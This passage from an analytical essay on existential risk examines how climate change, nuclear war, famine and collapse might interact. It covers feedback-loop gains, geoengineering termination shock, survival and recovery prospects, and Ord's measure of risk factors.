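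An optimal plan shows what is physically possible, but real governments would do worse. They would have to make good decisions quickly, just after a war had destroyed ports, power stations and factories in several of the largest economies. Trade would also be hard to keep going. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* that a sudden loss of sunlight would cut food imports by 50% to 100% in many countries, which could spread hunger further.

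*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a harsher case, in which the United States loses all of its farming at once. It identifies bacteria grown on natural gas as one of the most scalable replacements. Companies already make protein this way, mostly for animal feed. Feeding the country on industrial food seems feasible with some advance warning, though people would also need other foods or supplements because the protein is not a complete diet. However, the analysis assumes that American industry is intact, which it would not be after a nuclear war with Russia, and the warning might be short.

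*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which works out balanced diets for the 150-million-tonne case, also lists damage to industry, energy supplies and trade among its main uncertainties. Resilient foods therefore look most promising for countries that escape attack. The figure of 5.3 billion deaths is for a world that adapts very little. Some adaptation seems likely, but how many lives it would save depends on planning that few governments have done.

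### Where people would survive

In the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, about 1.4 billion people out of a population of 6.7 billion would still have food at the end of the second year. The bombs would kill some of them, leaving between 1 and 1.4 billion survivors. These figures assume that each country feeds as many people as its supplies allow. More would die if a country spread its food more thinly or fought over it.

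In most countries, fewer than a quarter of people would survive. Food supplies would fall by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, and by 65% in India. Australia would do far better because its wheat harvest would shrink only slightly or even grow in the cooler weather, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Xia and colleagues expect both to receive many refugees. The Australian result is less certain because the crop model does not simulate killing frosts.

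*No Place to Hide*, a study of how different regions would cope with global catastrophes, also finds that the Northern Hemisphere is highly vulnerable to nuclear war and that the Southern Hemisphere might fare better. Many remote islands are unlikely to be targets. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which mixes of frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter without any foreign trade.

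*Extinction of the human species* similarly considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. A billion survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 1800. They would face more than a decade of abnormal cold, and the fourth premise of the cascade argument concerns whether they could rebuild afterwards.

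## Feedback loops proposed between climate, conflict and nuclear war

The simplest cascade runs one way, from climate disruption to war, nuclear use and famine. The chain becomes a feedback loop when its last event acts back on its first. For example, a drought might ruin a harvest and lead hungry people to overthrow their government. If the new rulers then let the irrigation canals silt up, the next dry year would ruin more of the harvest, completing the loop. Loops could turn a shock that most societies would survive into one that they would not.

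### How much a loop adds

Loop gain, written *g*, is the fraction of a shock that returns after one trip round the loop. Suppose a drought destroys 10 units of food and the unrest that follows destroys another 5, so *g* is 0.5. The loss of those 5 units causes more unrest, which destroys 2.5, and so on. The losses add up to 20 units, twice the original. In general, the total is the first shock multiplied by

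1 + *g* + *g*<sup>2</sup> + *g*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

At a gain of 0.9, each round does 0.9 times as much damage as the one before, and the total is ten times the first shock. At a gain of 1 or more, each round does at least as much damage as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Real damage would stop growing at some point, for instance when people had no harvest left to lose.

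Small errors in estimating the gain matter much more when it is near 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to 2.2 times the first shock, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20 times. A dampening loop has a negative gain, so a gain of −0.5 shrinks a shock to two-thirds of its original size. The gains of loops that act on the same thing roughly add together, so an amplifying loop of 0.6 and a dampening loop of −0.3 leave a net gain of 0.3. That multiplies a shock by 1.4, compared with 2.5 for the amplifying loop alone.

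Climate sensitivity is a real example of feedbacks amplifying an initial effect. A doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2 °C of warming without feedbacks and 3 °C with them, the latter being the IPCC's best estimate, which Kemp and colleagues quote. The feedbacks multiply the initial warming by 2.5, so their combined gain is 0.6. The likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C corresponds to gains between 0.52 and 0.70.

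The gain also doesn't measure how long each round takes. At a gain of 0.9, ten rounds deliver about 65% of the eventual total damage. Those rounds take less than a year if each lasts a month, but two centuries if each lasts twenty years, which gives people much more time to interrupt the process.

### The death spiral

In one of the "global systems death spirals" proposed in 2021, climate change destroys habitats and species, and farms lose fertile soil and the insects that pollinate crops. Food becomes scarcer, which contributes to conflict and state failure. Troubled governments then stop policing forests and land rights, so people destroy more habitat. Eventually a shrinking society lacks the energy and resources to repair the damage, and the spiral sustains itself.

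The first link, from ecological loss to hunger, is real but looks slow. A UN report on soils estimated that erosion reduces crop yields by about 0.3% a year, which would add up to a loss of roughly 10% by 2050. Ray's study projected that yields would grow too slowly to meet demand, but that world production of the main crops would still rise by at least 38% over a similar period. Estimates of species loss vary widely. The death-spiral researchers cited a 2004 estimate that climate change could commit 15% to 37% of species to extinction by mid-century. A later synthesis by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that climate change would put 5% of species at risk of extinction at 2 °C of warming and 16% at 4.3 °C. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza doubted in 2018 that such losses could threaten civilisation, partly because species from elsewhere often replace those lost.

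Researchers have studied the second link, from hunger to conflict, more than the others, and they mostly find that climate matters much less than poverty and bad government. The third link has some support from conservation research, which counts conflict and political instability among the main causes of biodiversity loss. But conflict can also have the opposite effect. People have largely stayed out of the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas since 1953, and it has become a refuge for wildlife.

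The gain of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If each of the three links passed on half of what it received, the gain would be 0.125 and the spiral would add only about 14% to the first shock. If the link between hunger and conflict is weak, the spiral could sustain itself only if another link were very strong. The researchers gave no strengths for any of the links and presented the spiral as a possibility that needed more study.

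Their spiral also does not include nuclear weapons. They thought climate stress might weaken the political system that has so far defused nuclear crises, but warned against assuming that nuclear war was the most likely way for political instability to cause a global catastrophe. The spiral therefore supports the cascade argument only indirectly.

### Diagrams of causes

Kemp and colleagues drew a wider diagram of how climate failures might spread, with solid arrows for amplifying links and dotted arrows for dampening ones. They wrote that in the worst case a "domino effect or spiral" could keep worsening the original risk. The diagram, which they describe as simplified, shows the direction of each effect but not its size.

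A causal map they cite, also from 2021, is based on 41 publications selected from about 3,000 in a systematic search. Each used data to study climate, food insecurity and one of three outcomes: deaths in conflict (20 publications), emigration (12) or starvation (9). The researchers drew a diagram for each publication and merged the diagrams, reducing about 950 variables and 1,150 links to 39 variables and 105 links. The finished map contains about 32,000 feedback loops.

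We can't judge the danger from that figure without knowing how strong the loops are. A diagram with many causal links contains a huge number of loops, and most long ones are probably weak. A loop of five links that each pass on half of a shock returns only about 3% of it. But 32 such loops would bring the total gain to about 1, so many weak loops could still be dangerous in combination.

A thick line on the map means that many studies examined a link, not that the link is strong. The arrows come from studies of different countries and periods, and no study followed one shock through a whole loop. Where studies disagreed about the direction of an effect, the team drew the version with the most support.

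The team found no data linking hunger, war deaths or emigration to the collapse of a modern society, because no modern society had collapsed in the sense historians use for ancient ones. World3, the best-known computer model of global collapse and the basis of the book *Limits to Growth*, cannot make up for the missing data because it treats the world as one unit, with no trade, migration or war between countries.

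### Export bans

Food export bans are the best-documented amplifying loop. Each ban raises world food prices, as in 2008, which gives other exporters a reason to impose their own. Each government may be acting sensibly for its own people, but together they worsen the shortage for importers.

The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated how much such policies contributed to the price rises of 2006 to 2008. They counted export restrictions and cuts in import taxes, which also shield consumers at home while adding to demand on the world market. Together these policies accounted for about 45% of the rise in the world price of rice and 30% of the rise in wheat. If they were the only feedback, the gain was 0.45 for rice and 0.3 for wheat, and the loop multiplied the original price rise by about 1.8 and 1.4 respectively.

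This loop is limited, because once every exporter has imposed a ban, no more bans can follow. Xia and colleagues estimate that about 350 million people would have gone short of food in 2010 without any trade, which gives a rough idea of the limit. That is below the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe, but in a nuclear winter the bans would come on top of failed harvests, and together they could easily pass those thresholds.

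The extra planting that brought prices down after 2008 counteracts this loop, but a season later. A government can impose a ban in a day, while a crop takes months to grow. After a nuclear war, this dampening effect might not come for years, because cold and darkness would stop farmers from growing more whatever the price.

### Rivalry and emission cuts

In a possible slower loop, warming makes great powers more hostile to each other, they cooperate less on cutting emissions, and the world warms further. Kemp and colleagues ask whether great powers could even fight "warm wars" over the remaining carbon budget, climate damage or geoengineering experiments. They raise this as a research question and do not estimate its likelihood.

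Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, simulated a world on the highest standard emissions pathway that starts serious cuts in 2030, 2040 or 2050, or never. By 2100 it is 0.39, 1.05, 1.6 or 2.13 °C warmer, respectively, than a world with moderate emissions. Each decade of delay therefore adds about 0.6 °C on this pathway, and probably less on the lower one that the world now seems to be following.

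Any estimate of how much warming delays emission cuts by making states more hostile is a guess, but even a generous guess gives a weak feedback loop. In the earlier calculation for neighbouring states, 2 °C of warming led to about 3% more disputes. If a doubling of disputes delayed emission cuts by ten years, a 3% increase would delay them by about four months and add 0.02 °C of warming, a feedback gain of 0.01. If the true effect were ten times larger, the loop would still add only about a tenth to the original warming.

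The calculation counts only disputes that arise through civil war, so it could miss a stronger route. Rivalry might also reduce emissions, because a government that fears losing its oil and gas imports in a war has a reason to build wind farms, solar farms and nuclear power stations. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Geoengineering interrupted by war

Solar geoengineering could make the link between warming and war much stronger. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of the problem, notes that reflective particles fall out of the stratosphere within one to two years, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a large programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had been masking would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

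*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a case in which governments use geoengineering while emissions keep rising, and then a nuclear war or pandemic leaves them unable to continue. Temperatures could rise by about 2 °C per decade, roughly ten times the current rate, until they reached the level they would have had without geoengineering. Survivors without fuel and fertiliser would be farming by hand in a climate that changed every few years. They might not know which crops suited the new conditions, or might lack the seeds. Baum and his co-authors could not rule out human extinction, though they called their account exploratory.

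If a nuclear war stopped stratospheric aerosol injection, soot from the war would only temporarily offset some of the resulting warming, known as termination shock. The soot would cool the Earth quickly, while the injected particles were still in the air and adding to the cooling. As both cleared, temperatures would rise past their pre-war level. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, described this sequence as "global frost followed by global furnace". They found no climate study that had simulated nuclear winter and termination shock together.

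A programme to cool the planet could help cause a war that ends the programme, completing a feedback loop. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra imagine the countries of South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa starting one while Russia objects, because it expects warming to help its farms and Arctic shipping. The dispute might contribute to a major war.

#### Whether the programme would stay off

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger by studying how bad the shock would be and neglecting how likely it is. They say a shock would occur only if a programme that was masking a lot of warming stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. Masking less than a few tenths of a degree would not be enough. About 92% of the particles would still be in the air a month after the programme stopped, and more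 than half after eight months. The oceans also warm slowly, so governments would have several months to restart the programme before temperatures rose much.

Parker and Irvine estimate that even a very large solar geoengineering programme would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. If the twenty largest economies shared the cost, world output would have to fall by more than 90% before their payments reached 1% of their combined income. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%. Parker and Irvine recommend that several countries keep spare aircraft, so that no single disaster could ground the whole system.

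Tang and Kemp reply that governments in a crisis do not reliably take cheap, sensible measures. They cite an estimate that 3 billion extra doses of Covid-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed low. They also think governments are most likely to turn to geoengineering in an emergency, when it would have to mask a lot of warming.

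Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war, the case that matters most to the cascade argument, could end a solar geoengineering programme however well governments had prepared. After a war between India and Pakistan, though, other countries could take over the programme if they had aircraft ready. SRM360's *What is termination shock?* suggests that a programme might also restart after a war that lasted only a year or two, but some of the warming it had masked would already have returned.

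#### How often it might fail

Estrada and colleagues calculated how unlikely a sudden, permanent stop to geoengineering would have to be for geoengineering to be worth the risk. A 1% yearly chance of such a stop means a 64% chance of one within a century. Without emission cuts, geoengineering would reduce expected economic damage only if the yearly chance stayed below about 0.5%. If the warming it had masked returned over twenty years instead of a few, the limit would rise to 4.5%. These results depend on a damage formula that they admit is partly speculative, and they chose the failure rates without estimating how often wars would stop geoengineering.

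Existing estimates of nuclear risk suggest that the stricter limit would be hard to meet. The top of Hellman's range for the risk of a full-scale Russian–American war, 0.5% a year, would be enough to reach it without counting pandemics or political opposition. Tang and Kemp cite another model that estimates the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the two countries at 0.9% a year.

In *The Geoengineering Put*, doubling the warming that a geoengineering programme masks would more than double the loss when the programme stops. But a sudden stop can release only the masked warming, so this loop also has a ceiling. Its gain is zero today because no government runs such a programme.

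Geoengineering could also dampen these feedback loops. Halstead argues in *Climate change geoengineering and existential risk* that it could reduce the risk of wars linked to extreme warming, and that the danger of termination shock is overstated. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra add that fear of an interruption to geoengineering might persuade countries to cut emissions faster, although geoengineering could equally make them less willing to do so.

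### Loops that dampen shocks

A collapse would reduce emissions, since fewer people with less industry burn less fuel. But because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long, the reduction would mostly prevent further warming and do little to reverse past warming. In 2020 the pandemic cut global carbon dioxide emissions by about 5%, and they were nearly back to their old level a year later.

Ending pollution would also cause some warming, because smoke and sulphur from factories and power stations reflect sunlight. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that such pollution offsets up to 0.8 °C of warming. Particles in the lower atmosphere last only days, so a sudden industrial collapse would cause a small termination shock even if no one had ever tried geoengineering. Survivors would feel this warming first, though the fall in greenhouse gas emissions would probably matter more over decades.

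Food aid works much faster. Grain sent from elsewhere during a famine reduces starvation and prevents unrest that might have made the famine worse. Like trade, aid works less well when a shock also hits the countries that could help. The researchers who described the death spiral doubted that aid alone could make up for a failure of the whole food system.

Adaptation is slower but can last. Farmers can change crops, dig wells and buy better seed, and governments can build grain reserves after one bad year to prepare for the next. These measures cost money, so poor and badly governed countries tend to adapt the least. Tang and Kemp note that farmers have so far adapted only modestly to climate change.

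Crises between nuclear powers also frighten their leaders. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Water scarcity has produced many more treaties than wars. But a single diplomatic failure can have irreversible results, and successful agreements can lapse, as New START did.

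### Which gains anyone has estimated

Of these loops, only the one through export bans has a strength calculated from real events, and its gains of 0.3 to 0.45 describe food prices. Climate models can simulate how fast temperatures would rise after geoengineering stopped, but the chance that war would stop it remains a guess. The death spiral and the loop through rivalry are proposed causal chains, with evidence for some of the individual links. There seems to be no published estimate of the gain of any loop that passes through nuclear war.

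The gain of such a loop would be hard to estimate because gain describes shocks that vary in size. A food shortage can be 5% larger or smaller, but a nuclear war either happens or does not. Climate stress and political tension could add a little to each other for decades, and the only visible sign would be a slightly higher yearly chance of war. The damage from a large nuclear war would depend much more on soot and food supplies than on anything the loop had done before.

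History gives a rough upper limit on the combined gain of all the loops, amplifying and dampening, for ordinary shocks. Droughts, price spikes and regional wars have happened in every decade since 1945, and none grew without limit, so the gain must usually have been below 1. This evidence cannot distinguish a gain of 0.3 from one of 0.8, because shocks die out in both cases.

It also provides little evidence about very large shocks, because the gain may rise with the size of the shock as donors run out of food and governments stop functioning. In the ball-and-valley picture, the hilltop is the point where the gain passes 1. Nobody knows where that point is or whether it exists.

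A loop can matter even if its gain is well below 1. If loops with a combined gain of 0.5 doubled climate change's effect on the chance of war, the 5% increase in the earlier example would become 10%, which is still small compared with the chance of war without climate change.

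## When a collapse would be permanent

Even the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled would leave about a billion people alive. A cascade ending in such a war would be an existential catastrophe only if those people or their descendants died out, never rebuilt anything like what they had lost, or built something terrible that lasted permanently. The fourth premise of the cascade argument is that this could happen, partly because the survivors would be living in a damaged climate.

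### Permanent losses that are not existential

A cascade could cause permanent losses, such as melted ice sheets, and still leave humanity able to recover. Kemp reports that six of the climate system's sixteen tipping elements, which keep changing by themselves once warming passes a threshold, are highly likely to tip at 1.5 to 2 °C. They include the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which nobody knows how to restore. Added carbon dioxide also lasts a very long time. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites climate models in which human emissions lengthen the present warm period between ice ages by 30,000 to 500,000 years. People would have to abandon coasts and change what they grow, at enormous cost, but neither change alone would stop a civilisation from existing inland.

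Institutions can also vanish for good, as the Western Roman Empire did in the fifth century. The city of Rome did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, according to a video by A Happier World that summarises the collapse chapter of William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Europe had been industrial for generations by then, so the permanent loss of the empire had not ended Europeans' ability to build cities and states.

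Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, define collapse by institutions. In their sense, a civilisation collapses when a society can no longer keep people safe, uphold the law and provide necessities such as food and water. They describe three scenarios:

- In a local collapse, vulnerable places break down while people elsewhere mostly adapt. They mention the Syrian civil war as a suggested example.
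- In the "broken world", a name they take from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, many cities and some states collapse. Those that remain work badly, with lasting shortages of food and water.
- In a global collapse, people have abandoned virtually every large city, no working nation state is left, and the world's population has fallen significantly.

They describe a global collapse developing from the broken world over a century or more, as further climate damage brings down the remaining weakened states. They do not present the scenarios as predictions, and admit that any account of how local collapses would spread is somewhat speculative. Part of their case for taking the worst two seriously is that the world might still follow the highest emissions pathway, which now looks much less likely than it did.

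Even a global collapse under their definition is not necessarily existential, because the definition does not specify what happens in the following centuries. The collapse would be existential only if humanity lost its capacity to rebuild.

### Whether anyone would survive

In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, considered how likely it was that a collapse of civilisation would cause human extinction within about a generation. She worked through three imagined catastrophes and gave her judgements in words.

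| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

The middle case is closest to a large nuclear war. Rodriguez expects many of its 800 million initial survivors to die in the famine and fighting that follow, leaving between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. Those people could live on leftover food and supplies for roughly one to ten years while they learned to farm and fish. She calculates very roughly that fallout from a present-day war between the United States and Russia might lethally contaminate up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land.

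Modern people may have lost the skills they would need to survive a collapse. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 men stranded in the Arctic in the 1840s, died in a region where the Inuit had long hunted successfully. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the techniques that would have saved such explorers. Using a technique during a famine is much harder than reading about it, but between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, so many survivors would have practical experience of growing food.

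Rodriguez also calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group died out would be 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in eight groups of a million, the chance would be 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or 92%. But that assumes a million people would almost certainly fail to keep even a small number alive, which she does not find plausible.

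The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that it understates the risk if they aren't. A 1% chance of a single cause that killed every group, such as an engineered disease, would by itself make extinction about thirty times more likely than 1 in 3,000. She also spent only a few hours on most of the questions behind her estimates and calls the work a first step. Even so, the margin for error is wide. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, and the worst famine estimate leaves more than ten thousand times the higher figure.

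A minimum viable population is the smallest isolated group with a good chance, usually above 90%, of lasting many generations. Baum and colleagues report estimates for humans ranging from 150 to 40,000. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have founded the first populations of the Americas and Polynesia. A genetic study described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* estimated that about 98.7% of the population ancestral to modern humans once disappeared. These cases make small groups look safer than they are, because groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study.

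Survivors must be able to reach one another to have children, so a thousand bunkers with forty people in each could fail to keep humanity going. Baum and colleagues add that a small population on a remote island might last for generations, but some disaster would probably wipe it out within thousands or millions of years. After a nuclear war, however, most survivors would probably be on continents or large islands, with room to multiply.

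Ord gave a similar judgement in his talk. He said he had not rated the existential risk from nuclear war higher partly because, with the arsenals of the time, "there isn't a known scientific pathway" from all-out war to human extinction. He added that there was no solid story about how such a war could permanently end civilisation either. This second claim bears more directly on the fourth premise, and it is easier to dispute because several people have proposed such stories, though not in much detail.

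Ord's remark is about what scientists have found so far, and they may have missed something. He also tied it to the size of the arsenals, which he expected to rise, "perhaps a long way". The number of usable warheads is rising only slowly, so his reason holds for now.

### Rebuilding farms and factories

History gives some reason to expect recovery. Jehn (2024) describes data on early societies in which the population of every region studied fell repeatedly, and most of these falls took 100 to 500 years to reverse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and the population recovered in about two centuries. But after these regional collapses, people from elsewhere could bring back seeds, tools and ideas, which nobody could do after a global collapse. Past collapses also killed no more than a fifth of humanity, according to A Happier World.

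MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would roughly equal the world population in 2500 BC, but they would have modern tools, buildings and libraries, and probably some engineers and chemists. He thinks they would probably reindustrialise, though it might take centuries. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, also concluded that survivors could reindustrialise, perhaps much more slowly than the first time. She has since labelled that work outdated.

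Baum and colleagues consider the recovery of farming separately from that of industry. They think survivors would probably keep farming or soon return to it, because they would remember how to farm and could use crops improved over thousands of years. Worn-out soil and a shortage of phosphorus for fertiliser would make farming harder. Baum and colleagues put only a small probability on farming being lost permanently.

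They are much less sure that industry would return. It began only once, in Britain, and then spread. The Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans had advanced farming societies and large trading networks but did not industrialise independently. Historians disagree about why Britain did. Some stress expensive labour and cheap energy, and others the scientific culture of the Enlightenment. If the cause was a rare combination of conditions, it might not recur after a collapse. Baum and colleagues think that industry, once lost, is about as likely to return as not. They drew their probability curves by hand to show that their estimates were tentative.

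One reason for more optimism is that survivors would know industry was possible, which nobody in 1700 did. They could take old machines apart to see how they worked and salvage refined steel from ruined cities. But their energy supply would be worse, because earlier generations have already burned the most accessible coal. MacAskill thinks that 80 million people without accessible coal would struggle badly to industrialise. Survivors could use wind and water power, and Baum and colleagues consider hydropower particularly promising. Baum and colleagues still expect later civilisations to be smaller than this one, mainly because of the missing fossil fuels, but say that nobody can conclude this with confidence.

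The missing coal would hinder some survivors less than others. Australia, which has some of the best prospects for food in a nuclear winter, is also one of the world's largest coal exporters. Its mines rely on heavy machinery, much of it imported, so mining could continue only if Australians kept enough of these machines running or replaced them with something simpler.

The chance that a collapse is permanent, *c* in the earlier calculation, is therefore roughly the chance that industry disappears everywhere multiplied by the chance that nobody ever regains it. The invented value of 10% could come from a 20% chance that industry disappears everywhere and a 50% chance that nobody regains it. Raising the first chance to 80% would make *c* 40%, while keeping it at 20% and making recovery 90% likely would make *c* 2%. Nobody has good evidence for either probability, and much depends on whether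 countries outside the war can keep industry going without trade.

### Climate change as a latent risk

The evidence that climate change causes wars between states is very thin. It may contribute to the cascade argument mostly as a latent risk, one that would lower the chance of recovery after a collapse with another cause.

Survivors of a large nuclear war could find 2 or 3 °C of warming far harder to live with than people did before the war. People adapt to heat with pumps, electricity, new seed varieties and imported grain, and the war would have destroyed much of the industry and trade that supply these. In a passage from his book, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill finds it hard to see how warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation, because temperate regions would suffer much less than the tropics and richer countries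 could adapt. This is a reasonable argument about a world that is still rich, but it could hide the danger, because few countries would be rich after a large nuclear war.

Warming would also return soon after a period of severe cold, and could exceed its pre-war level once industrial pollution was no longer masking part of it. Survivors who had spent a decade learning to grow cold-hardy crops would have to switch again, and might already have eaten the seed they needed to do so.

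That account of a harder first century is plausible, but it is less clear that warming makes a permanent collapse more likely. Over many thousands of years, it might make one less likely. For about the last million years, warm periods have come about once every 100,000 years and lasted roughly 15,000. The present one began more than 10,000 years ago, and farming began during it. Survivors who had lost farming might have little time to reinvent it before the next ice age, which past emissions would delay. But warming could also expand deserts and increase disease. Baum and colleagues expect the chance of regaining farming to drop while greenhouse gas levels are high and to rise again as the climate cools towards the conditions in which farming first appeared. They conclude that the net effect of emissions is unclear.

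Coal links climate change more firmly to the permanence of a collapse. Each tonne burned warms the planet and leaves less for survivors who might need it to industrialise again. Cooling the planet with reflective particles would counter the warming but would not replace the coal.

Steel and colleagues describe a related mechanism called exogenous shock vulnerability, in which climate change weakens a society and then a war or pandemic that it would otherwise have withstood brings it down. A society weakened before a war is more likely to collapse when the war comes, which raises *f*, the chance that nuclear use leads to worldwide famine and collapse. In the lifeboat case, a damaged climate makes recovery less likely after the war, which raises *c*. In the invented example, increasing *f* from 50% to 60% would add 1 in 10,000 to the existential risk, while increasing *c* from 10% to 15% added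 2.5 in 10,000. The effect of *c* is larger only because the example assumed a proportionally larger change in it, and nobody has measured either change.

### Further wars and worse governments

Rodriguez left out the possibility of a second catastrophe, and survivors would be poorly placed to withstand one. Some might still have nuclear or biological weapons. She thinks these weapons would be very unlikely to kill everyone, because people would be scattered in groups with little contact. The exception she finds most persuasive is a world in which nearly all the survivors live in one region. If Australia were the main refuge, for example, one group there might use a nuclear weapon against another without realising that the fallout could make the continent uninhabitable for both.

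Recovery would not remove the danger either. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* criticises researchers for treating the problem as solved if survivors would regain a technological civilisation. The chance that humanity flourishes after a catastrophe is the chance that it recovers multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. Suppose today's civilisation has a 50% chance of lasting success. Suppose also that survivors of a collapse would have a 90% chance of recovering but, with fewer resources and perhaps the same weapons, only a 30% chance of then succeeding. The collapse would reduce humanity's prospects from 50% to 27%, even though recovery was very likely. If the second civilisation learned from the first and had the same 50% chance of success, humanity's prospects would fall only to 45%.

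Haydn Belfield reaches a similar view in a 2023 book chapter, *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, which he summarised in a comment on A Happier World's video. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, though nobody can rule out either. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. *Population After a Catastrophe* likewise argues that non-existential catastrophes would probably make the future worse by reducing resilience and locking in bad values.

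The argument about values is plausible but hard to test. Hunger and insecurity might favour armed rulers over elected ones, and a small surviving population could pass on whatever beliefs it happened to hold. Some survivors might refuse to rebuild industry because they blamed it for the disaster. But people who had lived through a nuclear war might also be more determined than anyone today to prevent another. There is no strong reason to assume that today's politics are the best a recovered world could have.

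### Three hard cases

#### Recovery after 10,000 years

If the survivors farmed for 10,000 years, then industrialised again and did well, about 400 generations would have lived without modern medicine. That would be an immense loss, but not an existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define it, because 10,000 years is only a hundred-thousandth of the billion or so years that the Earth should stay habitable.

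Baum and colleagues point out that how much a delay matters depends on how a civilisation grows. If its size eventually reaches a limit, a delayed civilisation gets there too, and the delay matters little in the long run. If it could keep doubling forever, a delay of *n* doublings would leave it 2<sup>*n*</sup> times smaller at every later date. A limit is the more realistic assumption, because an economy growing by 1% a year would double more than 140 times in 10,000 years, which no economy confined to the Earth could do.

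The survivors could also die out before they recovered. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each century, the risk would be about 1%. Even if they did recover, the collapse could count as existential on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition if recovery had looked unlikely at the time.

#### A million years of farming

Suppose 500 million people farm for a million years, never industrialise, and then die out. If they lived for 50 years on average, that would be ten trillion lives, which is more than a thousand times the number of people alive today but only a thousandth of the future lives that Bostrom calculated were possible. Bostrom and Ord would both count this as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp's objection applies here, and some people might think ten trillion reasonably happy lives were a good future. Everyone could still agree that the farmers' inability to stop a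 large asteroid would be a serious weakness.

A temporary obstacle, such as a bad climate or a lost skill, would probably not stop people from industrialising for a million years, but the lasting loss of a resource could. If the past pattern continued, the Earth would go through about ten warm periods in that time. As a very rough estimate, Baum and colleagues suppose that a third of warm periods suit the development of farming. If people industrialised in half of the suitable periods, the chance that they never did so in the million years would be about 16%. If they managed it in only one in twenty, because the easily mined coal was gone, the chance would be about 85%.

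#### A recovered tyranny

In the third case, the survivors rebuild factories and hospitals and the population quickly returns to eight billion, but under a brutal world government. By Steel and colleagues' definition the collapse is over, because the government provides security and food. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on how long the regime lasts. Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, and the same reasoning would cover one that lasted five centuries and then fell. If nobody could ever overthrow the regime, Ord would call it an unrecoverable dystopia.

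A collapse would account for only part of the risk of permanent tyranny after it, because the world could also end up with one without a collapse. If the chance were 10% without a collapse and 15% after one, the collapse would have added five percentage points. There seems to be no published estimate of either probability.

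## Whether a cascade is a separate risk or a risk factor

The fifth premise of the cascade argument is that separate estimates of the risks from climate change and nuclear war leave out the danger of the two together. If the premise is false, a chain from drought to nuclear war could still happen, but estimates of nuclear risk would already include it, and adding it would count it twice. Testing the premise requires a way to measure how much something contributes to existential risk when it does harm mostly by making something else worse.

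### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord adapted such a measure from global health research. Health researchers can sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart disease, and can also estimate how many of those deaths would not have happened if nobody smoked. The two counts overlap because many of the people smoking kills die of lung cancer, so adding deaths from smoking to deaths from lung cancer would count those people twice.

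In *The Precipice*, Ord lists existential risks such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and then asks how the total would change if some condition that affects several of them were different. A condition that raises the total is an existential risk factor, and one that lowers it is a security factor. Let *X* be an existential catastrophe within the next century, and let *f* be the level of a factor, such as the danger of war between great powers. Ord compares three levels: the lowest that people could achieve (*f*<sub>min</sub>), the present level or status quo (*f*<sub>sq</sub>), and the highest it could reach (*f*<sub>max</sub>). The factor's contribution to existential risk is

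Pr(*X* | *f* = *f*<sub>sq</sub>) − Pr(*X* | *f* = *f*<sub>min</sub>),

where Pr(*X* | *f* = *f*<sub>sq</sub>) means the probability of an existential catastrophe given that the factor is at its present level. The contribution is the amount of risk that would disappear if people reduced the factor as far as they could. Its potential is

Pr(*X* | *f* = *f*<sub>max</sub>) − Pr(*X* | *f* = *f*<sub>sq</sub>),

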